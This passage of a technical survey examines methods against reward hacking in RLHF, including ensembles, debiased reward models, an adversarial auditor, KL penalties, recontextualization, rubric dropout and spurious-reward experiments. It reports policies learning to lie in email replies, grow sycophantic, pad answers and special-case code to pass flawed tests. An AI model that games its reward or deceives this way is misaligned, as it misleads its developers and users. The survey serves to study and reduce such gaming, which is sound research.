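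Comparing the three rules partly separates the two causes. All three use the same five models, so more data or larger models can't explain a difference between them. If the gain from averaging is treated as the effect of better accuracy, any further gain from the other two rules comes from their caution. By the gold model's scores, all three rules improved on single reward models by up to about 30 percent without label noise and about 75 percent with it. These percentages depend on where the gold score's zero lies, so win rates are easier to interpret.

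| Reward model size | Optimization | Mean | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-12,500 | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 44 million | Best-of-12,500 | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-12,500 | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 7 million | PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

*Share of comparisons that ensembles won against single reward models, with 25 percent label noise (Coste and colleagues).*

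In best-of-n, averaging accounts for two thirds or more of the advantage over a single model. With the 44-million-parameter models, averaging accounts for nearly all of the advantage, even though the mean had begun to overoptimize. In PPO, it accounts for less than half. This makes sense if caution matters more when a policy can move towards answers that one model overrates. The PPO figures vary by 3 to 4 points depending on which single model is the opponent, so the exact shares are uncertain.

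In PPO, the two cautious rules also needed a KL penalty of 0.01. With it, performance stayed stable for 10,000 steps. When the labels were noisy, the mean rule did best with a penalty of 0.1.

With noisy labels, disagreement among the five reward models grew about 2.5-fold when PPO optimized their mean score, which suggests that the policy was finding answers that only some of them overrated. With the variance penalty, disagreement grew by about 20 percent. This smaller rise is weak evidence of less exploitation, because the penalty directly trains the policy to keep disagreement low.

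Coste and colleagues didn't test a single reward model as accurate as the ensemble. They compared each ensemble with its own members, which are probably less accurate than the average of their scores. A fair control would be a single model, trained on more data or built on a larger base, that ranks the same held-out pairs as well as the ensemble does. If the ensemble still withstood stronger optimization than this model, held-out accuracy couldn't be the reason. The control would need several seeds, because among the single 44-million-parameter models trained without label noise, the one with the highest validation loss didn't overoptimize, while others with lower losses did.

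### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much an ensemble's benefit depends on differences between its members. They compared ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining seeds to ensembles of five that shared a pretraining seed and differed only in their fine-tuning seed.

| Scoring rule | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
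|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Different fine-tuning seeds, minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Different fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Different pretraining seeds, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |
| Different pretraining seeds, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |

*Win rates against the starting policy for reward models with 3 billion parameters, judged by a larger reward model (Eisenstein and colleagues).*

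The two kinds of ensemble have the same number of members, model size and preference data, and their members have nearly the same held-out accuracy. The extra benefit of different pretraining seeds must therefore come from errors that overlap less, so that averaging removes more of them. This makes the scores for the answers being compared more accurate, and it doesn't require conservative scoring.

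The minimum did worse than the mean in all four comparisons, as the calculation for ordinary noise would predict. This is consistent with Coste and colleagues' results, because choosing the best of 64 answers gives a KL divergence of at most 3.2, compared with at most 8.4 for the best of 12,500, so a single model's large errors had less chance to decide the outcome. With the smallest reward models, the cautious rules did slightly better than the mean on Reddit summaries.

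Under reinforcement learning, the ensembles delayed overoptimization but didn't prevent it. When Eisenstein and colleagues lowered the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 for assistant replies and the smallest reward models, the judge's score fell from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single model, from 1.50 to 0.04 with the mean over fine-tuning seeds, and from 1.75 to 1.22 with the mean over pretraining seeds. Evaluation by a language model that hadn't been trained on the same preference data showed more reward hacking than this judge's scores did.

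Every member of the ensemble gave some exploits a high reward. These included the lists mentioned earlier. Policies trained to summarize Reddit posts also wrote summaries twice as long and copied passages twice as long from the original. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left fewer numbers to get wrong. On that task, ensembles helped little and the choice of seeds hardly mattered. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction when answers are unlike the training data, so they agree on the answers where disagreement would be most useful as a warning.

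Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why no combination of the scores can reveal such errors. They split each model's error into a part c that all the models share and a part u that is its own. If the parts are independent, then

variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/k

expected disagreement = (1 − 1/k) · Var(u)

Disagreement within an ensemble doesn't depend on an error that all its models share. For example, suppose every model overrates lists by one point. The scores would be the same if lists really were one point better and the models were right. Only evidence from outside the ensemble can distinguish the two cases.

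They also bound the harm that the remaining error can do. If a rule picks the highest-scoring of K answers, its expected loss compared with the best of those answers is at most

2 · √(2v · log K)

where v is the variance of the average's error, or a somewhat larger number if the error isn't normal. With five models and σ² = 1, v is 0.2 for independent errors and 0.6 for errors with a correlation of 0.5, which makes the bound 1.7 times as large. Raising K from 64 to 4,096 makes it 1.4 times as large. So correlation between errors can matter more than a large increase in the number of candidates. The result excludes the heavy-tailed errors that cause the worst declines in best-of-n, and it gives an upper limit rather than the expected loss.

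Researchers can get outside evidence from a random gold audit, in which a trusted evaluator grades a random sample of the selected answers. If 5 percent of selected answers contain a shared exploit, a random sample of 100 has a 99.4 percent chance of including at least one. An audit of only the answers on which the models disagree most might include none, because the models agree about a shared exploit.

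The evaluator's own mistakes complicate such an audit. Researchers measure each model's error by subtracting the evaluator's grade from the model's score, so a mistake in the grade shifts every model's measured error and looks like an error the models share. Afrin and Shihab show that using two evaluators can solve this problem if the evaluators' mistakes are independent of each other and of the models' errors. Researchers measure the models' errors against each evaluator separately and calculate the covariance between the two sets of measurements, which removes the evaluators' noise. Afrin and Shihab recommend evaluators of different kinds, such as an exact checker and a held-out judge.

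### Removing a known bias

If researchers know what a reward model overrates, they can try to remove that preference. *ODIN* (2024) does this for length. The reward model computes a quality score and a length score from the same features, and training fits their sum to human choices. Extra terms in the training objective make the length score follow the answer's length, push the quality score's correlation with length towards zero, and keep the weights for the two scores orthogonal. Developers then discard the length score and train the policy on the quality score.

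The paper claims that this removes reward hacking on length at its source. The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 70.1 to 69.2 percent. Yet GPT-4 rated policies trained against the quality score above policies with similar answer lengths trained against an ordinary reward model. The result held for both PPO and ReMax, a simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm. Eight students also preferred the new policies at matched lengths, although they had been instructed to value brevity.

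Held-out accuracy fell, so it can't explain the improvement. *ODIN* is therefore one of the clearer cases where exploitation decreased without the reward model getting better at ranking ordinary answers. But the result depends on how often the better answer is also the longer one.

| Test pairs | Ordinary reward model | *ODIN* |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer is longer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Preferred answer is shorter | 39.3% | 45.4% |
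| Equal mixture of both | 63.1% | 63.9% |

*Accuracy reported in the paper, with the equal mixture calculated from it.*

In the paper's test data, the preferred answer was longer in 66 percent of pairs, which favors a model that rewards length. If that share were below about 58 percent, the debiased model would be more accurate than the original model. Debiasing therefore makes the reward model slightly less accurate on the original mixture, but would make it slightly more accurate on a balanced one.

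The most useful ablation keeps the ordinary reward model and subtracts a fixed amount per token during reinforcement learning. This length penalty also improved the results, but less than *ODIN* did. The paper explains the gap by arguing that a fixed penalty can remove only a linear relation between score and length. The researchers ran fewer experiments with the penalty, though they matched the other training settings.

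Another ablation left out the term that keeps the two sets of weights at right angles. That version matched the ordinary model's accuracy of 70.1 percent and had almost no correlation with length, so comparing the two models would be close to the matched comparison missing from the ensemble experiments. The paper compares this version's policies with those of the full method, which did better. Comparing this version's policies with the ordinary model's would show what removing the length bias achieves at equal held-out accuracy.

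### Removing biases that nobody has named

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, try to remove any reward model preference that doesn't depend on the prompt, such as one for bold type or a stock opening phrase. They add training pairs that contain answers to other prompts. They label an answer written for the prompt as the winner over one written for another prompt, and label two answers written for other prompts as a tie. A long or heavily formatted answer then appears as the loser about as often as the winner, so its length or formatting no longer helps the model predict the label.

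Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.61 to 84.15 percent. Accuracy rose from 51.5 to 65.6 percent on difficult chat questions and from 78.5 to 83.9 percent on safety, but fell from 94.6 to 90.6 percent on reasoning and from 97.8 to 96.5 percent on ordinary chat. For policies trained with DPO on the new model's preferences, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 33.5 to 52.5 percent, the raw win rate rose from 41.1 to 43.3 percent, and answers became 29 percent shorter.

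Liu and colleagues present these results as evidence of less reward hacking, but a more accurate reward model would also produce better policies. DPO gives a policy little opportunity to exploit the reward model, so their best-of-n results are more informative.

| Reward model | Best of 8, raw | Best of 64, raw | Best of 8, length-controlled | Best of 64, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
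| Ordinary | 50.1% | 57.6% | 36.9% | 40.5% |
| RRM | 53.2% | 63.0% | 47.7% | 62.8% |

*Win rates on AlpacaEval (Liu and colleagues).*

The new model picks better answers at both n = 8 and n = 64, and its advantage is larger at 64. Going from 8 to 64 answers raises the distance √KL from 1.10 to 1.78. Under the best-of-n formula from the gold-model experiments, the advantage should then grow 1.6-fold if only α improved and 2.6-fold if only β did. It grew 1.8-fold in raw win rate and 2.1-fold in length-controlled win rate, which would be consistent with improvements in both. However, the raw advantage is only 3 to 5 points, with a standard error of roughly 2 points, and win rates need not follow a formula for gold scores.

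Planting a flaw in the training data gives more direct evidence about exploitation. Liu and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10 percent of the preferred answers, then added it to randomly chosen candidate answers in best-of-n. The ordinary reward model selected answers with the phrase more often than the new one did. The phrase had nothing to do with quality, so the new model was less exploitable in this respect. The test doesn't show how much of the improvement on AlpacaEval came from ignoring such features.

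In their ablation, Liu and colleagues removed the tied pairs. This changed little, lowering the length-controlled win rate from 52.5 to 51.7 percent and raising the MT-Bench score (a rating of two-turn conversations) from 8.31 to 8.44. A more important control would match the amount of training, since the new model learned from 2.4 million pairs and the old one from 700,000, each in one pass. Further passes didn't help, so extra training steps alone probably don't explain the gain, but extra pairs of a different kind might have produced it too.

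Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, remove unnamed biases by limiting what the reward model can remember about an answer. Their model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a noisy vector and calculates the score from that vector alone. Training maximizes

I(S; Y) − c · I(X; S | Y)

where I is mutual information (how much one variable reveals about another), S is the vector, Y the human preference, X the answers, and c the price of keeping information. Details that don't help to predict preferences cost more than they contribute, so the model tends to drop them.

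Miao and colleagues also change the regularizer, the term that keeps a policy close to its starting point. They replace the KL penalty with one proportional to the distance between an answer's vector and those of the starting policy's answers, measured relative to how much the starting vectors vary. They argue that this penalty restricts only answers whose vectors in the reward model are unusual, whereas a KL penalty restricts the wording of every answer.

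The results cover several combinations, so they resemble those of a factorial experiment. GPT-4 judged the policies on prompts that test helpfulness and on prompts that try to elicit harmful answers.

| Comparison | Helpfulness prompts | Harmfulness prompts |
|---|---|---|
| InfoRM against ordinary reward model, no regularizer | 72.3% | 78.0% |
| InfoRM without regularizer against ordinary reward model with KL penalty | 77.3% | 53.3% |
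| InfoRM with new regularizer against InfoRM alone | 52.0% | 61.5% |
| InfoRM with new regularizer against InfoRM with KL penalty | 72.0% | 52.9% |

*Win rate of the system named first, with ties counted as half, for policies based on Llama 2 7B. Calculated from results reported by Miao and colleagues.*

On the harmfulness prompts, most of InfoRM's advantage disappears once the ordinary reward model has a KL penalty. With three other base models, InfoRM without a regularizer won 46 to 52 percent of the time in the same comparison. A KL penalty doesn't improve a reward model, so the ordinary model must have been losing mainly because the policy exploited it. On the helpfulness prompts, the ordinary system did worse against InfoRM with the KL penalty than without it, and InfoRM's advantage remained. That advantage may reflect better ranking, or exploitation that the penalty didn't stop.

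The main comparisons don't test the ordinary reward model with the new regularizer. Miao and colleagues report that exploits don't reliably stand out in an ordinary reward model's internal features, so the regularizer needs InfoRM. But researchers could take the reward from the ordinary model and use InfoRM only to calculate the regularizer's distance. That run would show whether the regularizer works without InfoRM's rewards.

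InfoRM's accuracy suggests that it is a better reward model on answers from new sources. With Llama 2 as the base, it ranked 73.7 percent of held-out helpfulness pairs correctly, compared with 73.6 percent for the ordinary model. On RewardBench, whose answers came from other sources, InfoRM scored 68.7 percent and the ordinary model 64.9 percent. InfoRM also scored 1.2 to 2.2 points higher on RewardBench with the other three base models. A team that checked only held-out pairs would conclude that the reward model was no better and attribute the whole gain from using InfoRM to less hacking.

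Miao and colleagues also measure reward hacking by the share of answers whose vectors are statistical outliers. Policies trained with the new regularizer produce few outliers, but the regularizer penalizes the same distance that is used to identify outliers, so this result would be likely even if the policy had found other exploits.

### Adding a detector of exploits to the score

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, search for exploits before training the final policy. They first train a "Hacker" policy to get high scores from a fixed reward model while evading an "Auditor", a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal features. The Auditor learns to separate the Hacker's exploits from answers that people preferred. In ordinary training, the reward is then

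R(x, y) · A(x, y)^γ

where R is the original score, A is the Auditor's estimate that the answer is genuine, and γ sets how severe the reduction is. Among answers with high original scores, this rule kept about 80 percent of the reward for genuine answers and 5 to 7 percent for exploits. It relies on positive scores, since multiplying a negative score by a number near zero would raise it.

Their main control retrains the reward model on the Hacker's answers and then runs ordinary reinforcement learning, without the Auditor.

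| Training method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Answer length (tokens) | Cheating on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% |
| *ODIN* | 48.4% | 67.2 | 192 | 38.2% |
| Reward model retrained on Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% |

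*Results for Llama-3.1-8B (Beigi and colleagues). Sycophancy means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees.*

Compared with ordinary PPO, retraining the reward model achieved 79 percent of the Auditor's reduction in sycophancy, 85 percent of its reduction in length and 64 percent of its reduction in cheating. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from examples of exploits, which any reward model could learn from. The Auditor's clearest advantage was preserving helpfulness.

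Beigi and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to checking continuously during training rather than repairing the reward model once. But they freeze the Auditor before the final training begins, so the product of R and A is a fixed score, just like the retrained reward model's. The control separates the value of the Hacker's data from that of the Auditor's design, but it doesn't distinguish better ranking from less exploitation.

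Their results also suggest that the Auditor may do more than mark down exploits. Among genuine answers with high scores, the rank correlation between the original and adjusted rewards was between 0.58 and 0.75. It would be close to 1 if the Auditor only marked down exploits. Grading a sample of these answers would show whether the new order is better.

In the *ODIN* row, a method designed to remove length bias also reduced sycophancy and cheating on code by 19 points each. Those exploits might have relied partly on longer answers. But helpfulness fell by 12 points, a little more than with a KL penalty, so the policy may have changed less in every respect. Comparing the methods at the same KL divergence from the starting policy would help to decide between these explanations.

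### The argument that robustness is a kind of accuracy

Researchers who build robust reward models can object that the distinction between accuracy and robustness is artificial. A reward model exists to guide optimization, so it should be judged by how it ranks the answers that optimization produces. Miao and colleagues describe reward hacking as a failure to generalize, in which a reward model learns features that predict preferences in its training data but not elsewhere. On this view, a more robust reward model is more accurate on unfamiliar answers, and held-out accuracy measures the same quality poorly.

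The evidence on debiasing fits this argument well. InfoRM was more accurate mainly on answers from new sources, and ODIN is more accurate when the test contains enough good short answers. Averaging also fits, because it reduces exploitation by removing error.

The argument is less convincing for the minimum and the variance penalty. Suppose five models score an unusual but correct proof 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5, and all give a mediocre answer 1.0. The mean ranks the proof higher, 1.5 to 1.0. The minimum ranks the mediocre answer higher, and so does the variance penalty if λ is above 1. A cautious rule can thus rank some good answers too low and still protect a policy from disastrous ones, so robustness and accuracy are different properties even on the optimized policy's answers.

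Even where the argument holds, a reward model's accuracy on unfamiliar answers depends on which answers are tested. A debiased model may rank the old policy's exploits correctly and still overrate something the old policy never wrote. Researchers can check for this by adding a third set of answers to the earlier test, which used answers from the starting policy and the old optimized policy. The third set comes from a new policy trained against the debiased model. If the debiased model is more accurate on the two older sets but not on the new one, debiasing has fixed the known exploits and the new policy has found others.

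## Changes to training that leave the reward model as it was

Unlike an ensemble or a debiased reward model, a change to the training alone doesn't change any answer's score, so a better reward model can't explain a gain. That doesn't mean the policy exploits the reward model less. The new method may optimize less, alter the reward the policy receives in practice, or improve the policy for reasons unrelated to the reward.

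### KL penalties and early stopping

Gao and colleagues tested the KL penalty with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. They trained with several penalty strengths and plotted each run's gold score against its KL divergence from the starting policy. All the runs followed the same curve, so penalized and unpenalized policies had the same gold score at the same divergence. Stopping the unpenalized run at the divergence where a penalized policy settled would have worked equally well.

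The penalty raised the proxy score at each KL distance but not the gold score, so the extra proxy score came from the proxy's errors. A likely reason for the higher proxy score is that some changes to a policy increase its KL divergence without raising either score, and a penalty discourages those changes first.

An invented example uses the reinforcement-learning formula from the gold-model experiments, with α = 1 and β = 0.5.

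| Run | Distance (√KL) | Proxy gain | True gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, full length | 5.0 | 5.5 | 0.98 | 4.5 |
| No penalty, stopped at the peak | 2.7 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 1.6 |
| With penalty | 2.7 | 3.3 | 1.36 | 1.9 |

*True gains calculated from the formula; proxy gains invented.*

The penalty made the gap larger than it was in the unpenalized run at the same distance. A team that instead compared the penalized run with the full-length one would see the gap shrink from 4.5 to 1.9 and report less reward hacking.

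Whether stopping sooner counts as less exploitation depends on which part of training it removes. Between distances 2.7 and 5, the proxy gains 2.5 points and the true reward falls by 0.38, so stopping at 2.7, where the true reward peaks, prevents exploitation. Stopping at distance 1 would give a true gain of 1.0 and a very small gap between the proxy and the true reward, but it would only reduce optimization, and the answers would be worse than at the peak.

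Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be sensitive to training settings. PPO's built-in limit on how far each update can move the policy from its recent version also slows the growth of KL divergence, but it seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, for reasons they couldn't explain. So researchers can't assume that every method of slowing a policy's drift is equivalent to early stopping, and they have to compare true reward at the same KL divergence.

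### Recontextualization

*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes a method that changes the prompts used in training but not the reward.

1. Developers name a misbehaviour that the reward might encourage, such as lying.
2. The policy writes answers to a prompt that discourages it, for example by adding an instruction to be honest to the user.
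3. The unchanged reward model scores these answers.
4. Developers swap the prompt for a more permissive one, which omits the instruction or even tells the policy to lie.
5. Training makes the high-scoring answers more probable as replies to the permissive prompt.

The first prompt makes lies rarer, so the reward has fewer of them to reinforce. The second prompt allows lying, so training reinforces honest answers even where lying is permitted. If a lie does get a high score, the policy learns it as a reply to a prompt that permitted lying.

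Inoculation prompting is a related method for training on a fixed set of answers that contain the misbehaviour. Developers add a request for the misbehaviour to each training prompt, and after training the policy misbehaves less under ordinary prompts. In reinforcement learning the policy writes its own answers, so asking it to lie also gives it more lies to learn from. Recontextualization avoids this problem by having the policy write answers under one prompt and training it on them under another.

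One experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B to write email replies. The researchers trained a reward model on pairs of truthful and deceptive replies, using a lie detector that caught 70 percent of the lies. They trained it to prefer the truthful reply when the detector caught the lie and the deceptive reply when it didn't, so about 30 percent of the pairs taught it to favour lying. After roughly 300 steps of GRPO, three versions of recontextualization had all reached a higher true reward than ordinary training, whichever prompt ordinary training used. A KL penalty strong enough to prevent lying also kept the policy from raising its training reward.

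True reward here was zero if GPT-4o judged a reply deceptive, and otherwise it was the reward model's own score. If the policy had learned to exploit a reward model error unrelated to lying, that would have counted as an improvement.

With a detector that caught 95 percent of lies, ordinary training alone reduced lying. Recontextualization with the same detector gave a lower true reward than ordinary training, although both improved on the starting policy. The better detector and recontextualization therefore interact negatively, as we would expect if both prevent the same exploitation.

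The researchers later found another reason for the gain with the weaker detector. GRPO ignores an answer if its probability has moved too far since the policy generated it. Swapping the prompt changes that probability, so many answers dropped out of the updates, which became more conservative. The results were comparable when the researchers swapped in random prompts or reproduced the pattern of lost updates in ordinary training. The results with random prompts suggest that much of the gain didn't depend on the prompts' content. The researchers now recommend a corrected calculation.

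This side effect can't explain the results of experiments that didn't use GRPO. In two of them, the researchers drew 50 answers per prompt from GPT-4.1-mini, picked the best according to a flawed score and fine-tuned the model on the picks. One score rewarded answers for meeting a crude measure, such as a keyword count. The other rewarded programs for passing three tests, the first of which was always wrong. Recontextualization reduced gaming of both scores. In the first experiment, a general prompt about overfitting to the evaluation worked better than one that named the specific exploit, so developers may not need to know exactly which errors the reward contains. One drawback is that the method trains the policy on replies that don't quite fit their prompts. In an experiment on sycophancy, it lowered performance on a test of following precise instructions by about 2 percent.

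### Correct labels can still increase hacking

Reversing the two prompts can increase hacking even if the training data contain no hacks. Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with visible tests, one of them wrong, and a system prompt telling it to pass the tests by any means. In 28 percent of its answers, the model wrote a special case to pass a test. The researchers kept only honest programs, checked them partly by hand, and fine-tuned the model on the resulting 146 examples without the system prompt.

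On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original. When the researchers trained on honest programs and left the prompt unchanged, hacking fell. The labels were the same in both cases, so label accuracy can't explain the difference.

The reasoning that came before the programs probably explains the result. Every program was honest, but half of the training examples mentioned the tests, 32 percent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 percent noted that a test was wrong. Fine-tuning reinforced this reasoning along with the programs, and without the system prompt, nothing in the input accounted for it. Training on the programs alone would test this explanation.

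The same examples increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked often to begin with. But for every model, removing the system prompt led to more hacking than keeping it. The evidence comes from one small coding task and supervised fine-tuning, so the effect may be weaker in reinforcement learning, where the policy can go on to hack and lose reward for it.

### Hiding some of the criteria

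*Rubric Dropout* describes a method of the same name that hides a random share f of each prompt's written criteria at every training step. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, and evaluation always uses the full list. A policy that has learned to satisfy one easy criterion therefore earns no reward for it at steps when that criterion is hidden.

It isn't obvious whether randomly dropping criteria leaves the reward as it was. GRPO first subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. The paper proves that, at this stage, dropping each criterion with probability f multiplies an answer's expected advantage by 1 − f. Scaling every advantage equally doesn't change which answers training favours, so the paper attributes the benefit to noise, which is largest for answers whose lead depends on a single criterion.

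But GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which depends on the criteria that remain. The paper notes this limit on its proof, and a small example shows how much it can matter. Suppose a group has two answers, where A meets one criterion worth 4 points and B meets three others worth 1 point each. With every criterion in place, A leads 4 to 3, and after the division its advantage is +1. Now suppose each criterion is dropped with probability one half.

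- In 8 of the 16 equally likely cases, A's criterion stays, so A leads and its advantage is +1.
- In 7 cases, A's criterion goes and at least one of B's stays, so A's advantage is −1.
- In the remaining case nothing is left and the answers tie.

A still has a higher average score than B, 2 points to 1.5, but A's average advantage falls from 1 to 1/16. The division gives narrow and wide wins the same weight, so training now favours answers that win under many different subsets of the criteria. With only these two answers, A keeps a small lead in average advantage. If the group also contains a third answer that meets none of the criteria, B's average advantage is about 0.2 higher than A's, although A still has the higher average score.

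Rubric dropout is therefore partly a new scoring rule, and it may rank answers better than the full list does. Researchers could check this on stored answers by averaging each answer's advantage over many random subsets and comparing the resulting ranking with the gold judge's. The change is probably smaller in practice than in the example, because the medical prompts have about 30 criteria each.

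| Training | Peak gold score | Later gold score | Later proxy score | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, all criteria | 31.2% | 28.2% | 68.5% | 98.0% |
| Medical, half hidden | 31.5% | 30.1% | 68.5% | 97.6% |
| Science, all criteria | 67.5% | 50.4% | 87.6% | 94.8% |
| Science, half hidden | 69.8% | 57.4% | 86.9% | 95.7% |

*Results for an 8-billion-parameter policy. Later scores are averages over steps 400 to 600, and the proxy score is the sum of the reported gold score and gap.*

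Policies trained with dropout earned nearly the same proxy score as those trained without it and a higher gold score, so slower training can't account for the difference. Dropout reduced the decline in gold score but didn't prevent it. On the science task, the gold score peaked near step 200 in both runs. By step 600 it had fallen by 21.5 points with all criteria and by 16.4 points with half of them hidden. Dropout's advantage lasted when the researchers trained for two full passes over the data.

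Most of these figures come from single runs, and results can vary between runs. On the medical task with a 4-billion-parameter policy, two runs with half the criteria hidden had later gold scores of 26.2 and 23.1 percent, compared with 23.2 percent for ordinary training. The paper's reported gain of 3 points is thus no larger than the difference between the two runs. The 2-point gain in the table is equally doubtful, but the 7-point gain on the science task is harder to attribute to chance.

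That gain may come simply from fewer answers being cut off. Late in ordinary training on the science task, every answer hit the length limit, and a gold judge would give a lower score to an answer that stopped before covering the question. A run with a simple length penalty would be a useful control.

The paper also tests block dropout, a variant for criteria that repeat one another. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50 percent chance of being hidden, all three are hidden only 12.5 percent of the time. Hiding them as a block raises this to 50 percent. Block dropout improved the gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in six comparisons. But the largest gain comes from the task and policy size with repeated runs, and the earlier pair of runs there favoured ordinary dropout by 1.1 points.

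### Gains from random and wrong rewards

A model's performance can improve without a better reward or less reward hacking. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized in mathematics, with GRPO for 300 steps. Before training, the model solved 49.4 percent of MATH-500 problems. The researchers then replaced the correct reward with progressively worse ones.

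| An answer earns a reward if | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| it is correct | +29.1 points |
| it matches the starting policy's most common answer | +27.1 points |
| it matches a common wrong answer | +24.1 points |
| a coin comes up heads | +21.4 points |
| it puts something in a box, as instructed | +13.8 points |

*Results reported by Shao and colleagues.*

The coin-flip reward has the same expected value, one half, for every policy, so no policy can exploit it, but it also ranks answers no better than chance. A researcher who saw only the 21.4-point gain would still have reason to think the reward was good.

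The worst rewards helped Llama and OLMo models little or made them worse. Even Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data ended. On that test, the correct reward did clearly better than the others, which changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues trace much of the gain to the model's existing tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before training, 65 percent of its answers included code, although the model could not run it. These answers were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for the others. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to 95.6 percent. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift alone would have produced nearly half of the gain, raising overall accuracy to about 59.5 percent.

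The model can also produce most of the improvement without training. Forcing each answer to begin with a sentence about using Python raised accuracy to 64.4 percent. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the same team, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised accuracy by 19.4 percent compared with the default prompt.

### Why a random reward can change a policy

Random rewards average out over many groups of answers, but within each group some answers happen to get higher rewards than the rest, and training makes those answers more probable. The policy therefore changes even though the reward doesn't favour any direction. Researchers disagree about why some policies tend to improve when trained this way.

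Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which limits how much each GRPO update can change a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20 percent, a probability of 0.8 can rise by 0.16, but a probability of 0.01 can rise by only 0.002. Clipping could therefore reinforce what the model already does often, such as writing code. In their experiments, the model improved with clipping but not reliably without it.

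Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *Exploration vs Exploitation* and found the opposite. Runs often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens, and by their calculation the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as clipping's contribution.

They propose instead that strong models have less to lose from random rewards. If n of G answers in a group are correct, a random reward costs the correct answers an expected

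n(G − n)/G

of the advantage that a correct reward would give them. For a group of 16, the loss is 4 with 8 correct answers and 1.75 with 14. But it is also 1.75 with only 2 correct answers, so the formula doesn't single out strong models. The expected loss also equals the whole advantage that a correct reward would have provided. The formula may explain why strong models suffer less, but it doesn't explain why any model improves.

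Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspect in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen had already seen the MATH-500 problems. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark published later, Qwen's rate was zero. Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved the model, random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model.

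*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) asks why, if the model had memorized the problems, its accuracy was so low before training. The chat format may be part of the reason. Wu and colleagues found that wrapping each question in Qwen's official chat template considerably lowered the untrained model's accuracy. Much of the apparent gain from training only restored the accuracy the model had without the template.

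Memorized test answers can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated problems. They trained copies of OLMo-2 saved at different stages of its original training. With random rewards, a copy from the end of general pretraining gained 4.3 points on average. A copy saved shortly afterwards, when developers had begun adding more task-focused data, started at 13.5 percent and gained an average of 26.8 points.

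Four of the eight runs with the later copy produced most of that average, reaching 59.0 to 77.5 percent. Across twelve copies from this later stage, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three. Accuracy that starts at 13.5 percent has far more room to rise than to fall, so a few lucky runs can produce a large average gain. A researcher who reported only the best run would be using the correct answers to choose it, and would be crediting the reward with information that came from the test.

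Mao and colleagues also trained the two copies on identical answers with identical random rewards, 16 times each. When the later copy had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier copy gained 2.9. Both copies saw the same number of correct answers rewarded by chance, so Chen and colleagues' account can't explain the difference. The later copy must have been closer to solving the problems than we could tell from its accuracy.

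The model may have needed little more from training than practice with the task's format. In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 to as much as 68.5 percent when the prompt still asked for a worked solution and a final answer, but never exceeded 23 percent when the whole prompt was random.

*Checking the Checkers* treats the dispute as open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. Researchers can guard against such gains without settling it. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends running a spurious reward as a control and testing several model families. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, subtracting the control's gain would leave only 7.7 of the 29.1 points gained with the correct reward, and the control needs several seeds because outcomes vary so much. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu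 add a requirement that takes less compute to check. A model trained with a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat the untrained model when the untrained model's prompt includes a few worked examples.

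## Process supervision

Switching from an outcome reward model to a process reward model changes both the scoring rule and the training. A process model learns from labels on individual steps, and its scores can reward each step during reinforcement learning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists process models as harder to hack than outcome models, whereas *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that process rewards are easier to hack if developers specify them badly. Both can be true, since scoring each step removes some exploits and creates others.

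### What changes when every step gets a score

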